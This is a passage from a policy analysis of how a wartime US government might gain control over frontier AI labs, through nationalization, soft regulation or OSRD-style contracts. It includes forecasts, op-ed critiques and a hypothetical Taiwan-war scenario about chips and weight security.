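| The government compels a company to build it | 3% | A military rival might make a breakthrough | The companies are already trying |

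The two forms that rely mainly on agreement account for 23 of the 34 points, while nationalization and compulsion account for only seven. Even the participants who expected a government project mostly expected the labs to join by consent.

The estimates are rough. Participants' ranges around the 34 percent averaged 11 to 61 percent, and the policy experts gave a higher estimate for a government project (40 percent) than the forecasters did (28 percent). A simple model based on the organizers' list of 35 earlier American innovations gave 59 percent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" stood at 13 percent.

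The question also did not assume a war. Five of the eleven participants said that legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, so the 3 percent forecast is probably too low for wartime. The forecast covers the years to 2035, so its accuracy is not yet known. The arrangements of December 2026 would not count as a government-led project, because the labs still decide when to train their models and the government buys access to the results.

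### Control without ownership

Other forecasters expect what they call soft nationalization, in which the government gradually gains control through regulation, contracts, security rules and limits on customers while the labs stay privately owned. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents full nationalization as a last resort. One of its authors commented that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

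The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026) describes government control increasing in stages. The government first uses tests and reports to learn what the labs are doing. It then sets conditions on some training runs, releases and customers. Later it brings the labs into classified work and gives them priority for chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The article names four possible triggers: a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

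This forecast matches events up to December 2026 better than the others, although the stages have overlapped. Labs were submitting models for voluntary tests while the government was restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and putting other companies' models on classified networks. The Cairo Review adds that Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Cloud companies may become informal regulators because they can see problems in models they host for others.

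The idea of soft nationalization is weak because it is so broad. The government also inspects banks and licenses airlines, and few people would say it has nationalized them. If every new rule counts as soft nationalization, the forecast is almost certain to come true.

A war game by RAND, a research organization that often works for the US military, gives the view some support. In *Infinite Potential*, players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for direct government support. The players focused on finding out what the labs could do and building a framework for working with them. However, players in an exercise do not face real losses, and in this one the company wanted the government's help.

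In April 2026 The Atlantic reported that AI companies had begun to take the possibility of nationalization seriously. Several senators had proposed laws directing agencies to study "potential nationalization", according to a summary by the news site Claw Times. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, had all discussed the idea publicly. Futurism quoted Karp as warning that companies that took away white-collar jobs and snubbed the military would bring nationalization on themselves. The Cairo Review interprets one of the bills, by Senator Marsha Blackburn, as a sign of contingency planning. By December the government had not taken over any lab.

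### What people want the government to do

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed a middle course in the *Washington Examiner* article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The government would define the goal, set the tests, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies, while the companies would build the models. The government would also fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and startups. Laye was certain that this would produce an AI able to speed up research tenfold within a year.

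By December 2026 the government had classified tests and was offering security help, but it was not coordinating the labs' computers, so his prediction is untested. Laye also overstated the workshop's result when he claimed it had confirmed that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. The participants gave a government-led consortium a one-in-seven chance.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against both outright government ownership of AI companies and softer forms of control such as government shareholdings. He argues that competition among many companies shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owns part of a company must decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with AI's risks through general regulation and broad-based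 taxes.

Anthropic's exclusion from defense business partly supports Thierer's worry about officials choosing among firms. His argument is weaker in wartime, when the government is the main customer for weapons and must choose among designs anyway. OSRD made such choices constantly, though it often backed several approaches at once. As of December, the talks about federal shareholdings that prompted his article had not led to any announced purchase.

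The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued from the left, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, that a few very rich men should not control AI, which he described as a weapon of mass destruction. Many readers thought he wanted the government to buy the companies out. He replied in a preface to a second version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

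The Act no longer lets the government take property, and the Constitution would still require payment, so Ackerman's plan would need a new law and a very different Supreme Court. He wrote that he wanted the American left to get comfortable talking about taking over industries, and his plan makes more sense as an attempt to widen the debate than as a forecast. The closest proposal in Congress is Senator Sanders's tax, which companies would pay in stock.

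### The argument for contracts, premise by premise

None of these writers argues from OSRD's record in detail, but that record suggests an argument that the government would choose contracts again:

1. The skill needed to build frontier AI belongs to private companies.
2. Speed matters in a war.
3. Contracts keep the skilled people working, and coercion drives them away or slows them down.
4. The government can get what it needs through a license, without owning the company.
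5. A government at war will therefore mobilize the AI labs by contract.

The strongest case that the skill to build advanced AI is private comes from jhallard, a former frontier-lab engineer, who writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that nobody has a reliable recipe for an advanced model. Labs depend on small groups of experienced researchers, on how well those people work together, and to a surprising extent on luck. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still did not regain its place among the leading labs. A federal agency on government salaries would probably do worse.

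The premise applies better to the next model than to the current one, because a finished model can run without the people who built it. It may also weaken as AI does more of the research. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing up to half of their lab's code in February 2025. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have replaced most lab employees by the time superintelligence arrives. If he is right, a government that took the weights and the computers would also get much of the skill.

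Contracts were the faster route in 1940, when universities began work before signing anything, and they still are if the lab is willing. According to jhallard, a model that the government obtains by force stops being one of the best within about three months.

If a lab refuses, the need for speed can favor a compulsory order. The NDRC spent months negotiating its patent clause with the companies in 1940, while the United States was still at peace. A government that needed a particular model during an invasion would be less patient. The need for speed can also favor central direction, as it did when the Army took over the uranium project.

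**Do contracts keep people working?** In a thought experiment by jhallard, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The lab obeys, but the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, investors lose confidence, and the government has to guarantee the company's bills in return for seats on the board. The government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind and by then, he writes, works at the speed of Lockheed Martin, one of the two companies Aschenbrenner offered as a model for the government's relationship with the labs.

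The details are invented, as jhallard says, and the sequence of events fails if few people leave or if their next employer is under the same orders. But the Army's experience at Montgomery Ward makes the slow cooperation believable. Many leading researchers are also rich enough to quit, and California does not enforce agreements that keep employees from joining competitors.

A contract does not guarantee researchers' loyalty either. Google employees supported Anthropic in court while Google was doing business with the Pentagon. Researchers who objected to a war could leave a willing contractor as easily as a seized company. Contracts probably keep more people at work than coercion does, but nobody has measured the difference at an AI lab.

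The weakest premise is that the government can get what it needs by license, because that depends on what it needs. A license was enough for radar, and it would also be enough if an AI lab accepted "any lawful use" and delivered models that ran on the government's own computers.

A license gives the government the right to use a model, but it does not stop the company from selling that model to others, make the company guard the weights properly, or supply more computers when they are scarce. The government would need extra contract terms, regulation or compulsory orders to get those things. The argument for contracts is therefore strongest when the military wants roughly what the labs already sell.

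### A war over Taiwan

A war would probably create several kinds of need at once. The scenario below is analysis, not a prediction from any of the sources, and its numbers are made up for illustration.

If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States went to war to break the blockade, American AI companies would have to rely mainly on the equipment they already had. Taiwanese factories make and package most advanced AI chips, and moving that work elsewhere would take years, according to Harris and Harris. The Taiwanese company ASPEED also makes about 70 percent of the small control chips that manage servers.

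Suppose AI companies own 10 million advanced chips and use six million to serve customers and four million for training and research. If 5 percent fail each year and nobody can replace them, about 9 million remain after two years. Each program could then get more computing power only by taking it from another, as happened with steel and copper in 1942.

The table applies the five conditions that ended OSRD's control of the uranium project to three tasks the government might want done.

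| Condition | Adapting existing models | One very large training run | Guarding weights from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private producer | No, several labs can do it | Partly, since the labs have the skill but none has enough chips | Partly, since companies cannot hold off a foreign intelligence service alone |
| Research overlaps with construction | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |
| Needs first claim on scarce resources | Only for a small share of chips | Yes | No, apart from security staff |
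| Government wants exclusive control | Of the adapted version only | Probably | Yes, over access |
| Could decide the war | Unlikely | Leaders would have to believe so | A theft could help the enemy decide it |
| Arrangement favored | Research contract | Government-directed project run by contractors | Compulsory security rules for private owners |

The Navy might want an existing model adapted to read intercepted Chinese messages or plan convoy routes on a ship without a network connection. A lab could assign a few cleared engineers and deliver an adapter that the government would own. This is close to an OSRD contract. If the work needed 50,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the total, a priority order to a cloud company could supply them.

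The government could fairly easily replace a lab that refused if the lab's competitors had similar models. If only one lab had a model good enough for the job, the government would be more tempted to compel it. The order would be easier to enforce if it covered only the existing model and not retraining.

**One very large training run.** The president might conclude that a much more capable model could win the war, and that China was trying to train one too. If the run needed six million chips for three months, the government would have to take two million from customers, a third of the chips serving them, even if every lab stopped its own research. No company would agree to that on its own, and no lab could make its rivals do it.

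The president could allocate chips under the Defense Production Act, since they would clearly be scarce and essential to defense. But someone would also have to choose which lab's methods to follow, connect different companies' data centers, and change the plan when early results disappointed. Those decisions would involve both research and construction, as they did at Hanford. A single authority could make them faster than competing companies could.

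This task meets most of the conditions that ended OSRD's control, which favors a government-directed project. The labs could still do the work under contract, as DuPont and the University of Chicago did, without being nationalized. The Department of Energy would be a natural supervisor, as Harris and Harris proposed. The Army might provide construction and protection. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by a serving general and a defense analyst, proposes this role and suggests using reserve and National Guard units to help build data centers and power supplies.

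One huge run would be risky, though. If success depends on luck as much as jhallard says, the government might do better to split the chips among two or three labs, much as OSRD backed five ways of making bomb material. Reassigning chips could also be faster than moving people. He thinks the government could shift existing data centers to another lab within weeks, but only if that lab could set them up and use them.

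If several labs have similar models, an enemy needs to steal the weights of only one, so security depends on the least careful lab. This is the main argument against relying on contracts, which would protect only the models of companies that signed. A wartime government would probably need a law covering every lab above some level of capability, whether or not it sold anything to the military.

The government could require isolated computers, limit who can reach a complete set of weights, and station its own people at the data centers without owning the labs. The CSIS proposal calls for teams of counterintelligence agents, signals analysts and cyber specialists, a wider mix than the Army used to protect the atomic sites.

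Data centers would need protection from attack as well as theft. Former special forces operators told Harris and Harris that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for at least six months, but that fairly cheap changes would prevent it. After such an attack, a lab might be unable to replace the lost chips and might have to move its work to a less secure site, where its weights would be easier to steal.

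Aschenbrenner expects researchers on the most sensitive work to face constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. A lab might lose some of its best people under such strict rules, particularly if it could no longer employ foreigners. Harris and Harris suggest private background checks because government clearances take too long. Labs could also lose fewer people if the government applied the strictest rules only to those with access to the complete model weights.
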